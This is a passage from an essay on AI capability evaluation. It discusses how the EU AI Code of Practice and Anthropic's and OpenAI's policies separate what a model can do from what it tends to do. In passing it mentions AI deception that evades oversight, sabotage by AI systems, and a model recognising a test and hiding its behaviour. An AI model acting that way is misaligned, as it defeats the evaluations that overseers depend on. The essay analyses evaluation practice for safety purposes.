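The European Union's guidance for AI developers already separates some of these questions. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool, written by independent experts, to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's chapter on the risks of the most advanced models has an appendix that sorts the possible sources of large-scale risk into capabilities, propensities, and a third group of affordances and other factors (*Safety & Security Chapter*, Future of Life Institute online edition).

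The division fits the example of the assistant's seldom-used calculator fairly well. The Code lists the ability to use tools as a capability and access to tools as an affordance. It also lists a "lack of performance reliability" as a propensity, which might cover an assistant that can use its calculator but seldom does. Under the Code, one can therefore record what the assistant can do, what it tends to do and what it has access to without first deciding whether it "has" the ability to multiply.

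The rules on elicitation, or bringing out a model's capabilities, also serve more than one purpose. The *Safety & Security Chapter* asks developers to minimise the risk of missing what a model can do, through methods such as better prompts, more computation, tools and further training. At a minimum, developers must match the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse the model, a requirement that suits someone assessing hazards. They must also match the conditions in which they expect others to use the model, including its scaffold and tools, which is more useful for predicting ordinary conduct.

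The chapter defines elicitation as work to "enhance" what a model can do, so that testers can measure the full range of abilities it could likely attain. This blurs the line between revealing a skill and creating one, which is often acceptable when assessing hazards. If attackers could do the same training, it matters little whether the skill existed beforehand. But a skill that appears only after training is weaker evidence of what attackers could do if they can't train the model.

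A refusal can make a skill harder to measure and also protect against its misuse. Developers have to give evaluation teams enough engineering support to find and fix refusals that might make a capability estimate too low. They also have to test their safeguards separately, including against attempts to get around them.

The Code and the endorsement test treat honesty differently. The *Safety & Security Chapter* defines deception as behaviour that "systematically produce[s] false beliefs in others", including behaviour to evade oversight. A system could meet the main part of this definition by repeatedly giving a false answer that it treated as true. Someone who accuses the system of lying needs to know whether it believed the answer, but a regulator concerned with the effects on users may not.

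Developers have some freedom in how hard they look for a capability. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) compares eight developers' practices with the Code's standard. These practices include setting flexible token limits in hacking tests and counting a task as solved if any of five attempts works.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still listed as the current version in early December, promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk, for example through evaluations of capability. It also says that the company can't yet say in much detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a danger threshold. That flexibility is understandable while methods are changing quickly, but "significant effort" could mean a day or three months, so a reader can't interpret a negative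 result without knowing what the testers did.

The policy separates ability from inclination when it discusses sabotage by AI systems. At first, an argument that a system is safe can rely heavily on the system's limited abilities. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the argument to combine several kinds of evidence, which may include tests showing that the system can't carry out such sabotage and evidence that it has no propensity to deceive or manipulate users. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) accordingly makes one claim about models' covert capabilities and others about misalignment. Either kind of evidence can fail on its own. A more capable successor may no longer have the limits that the first argument relied on, and a model that recognises a test may hide how it would behave elsewhere.

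*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reports that OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, so a failure to find a capability is a provisional result.

### Does this make the answer arbitrary?

It may seem odd that what a system believes or can do depends on who is asking. One evaluator says that the assistant can write break-in programs and another says that it can't, though both seem to be talking about the same weights. Schwitzgebel avoids this problem in the case of the child by saying that our interests change only the best short description of her mental state, not the state itself.

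The statements "it writes break-in programs after a week of expert prompting" and "it almost never writes them when users plainly ask" can both be true of the assistant. Similarly, a bridge may be strong enough for a car but too weak for a loaded lorry, so two drivers can give different answers about whether it is strong enough without disagreeing about the bridge. Either driver could still be wrong about the load it will bear, and neither statement about the assistant is true just because someone finds it convenient.

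Test results can mislead when people leave out the conditions. A developer who wants to release a model might say that it "can't write break-in programs" after testing only plain requests. If 500 such requests produced no working program, it would be more accurate to say that, without tools or special prompts, the model probably writes one less than 0.6% of the time (the upper limit at 95% confidence, if the requests were independent and typical). This helps predict what ordinary users will see, and the stated conditions make it clear that the result is little help in predicting what a determined attacker could get.

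Stating the conditions doesn't remove every disagreement. If two evaluators are assessing hazards and only one manages to bring out a skill within an attacker's means, they can't accept both answers, because that success shows the hazard exists. But if two evaluators report different rates of ordinary use, both may be right, because they may have studied different users.

An evaluator can also describe a test accurately but have chosen the wrong test. For example, an evaluator who expects only amateur attackers may spend an afternoon trying to elicit a capability, fail, and report that accurately. If a well-funded team then spends three months on the same model and succeeds, the evaluator's report is still true, but it was a bad basis for deciding that the model was safe to release.
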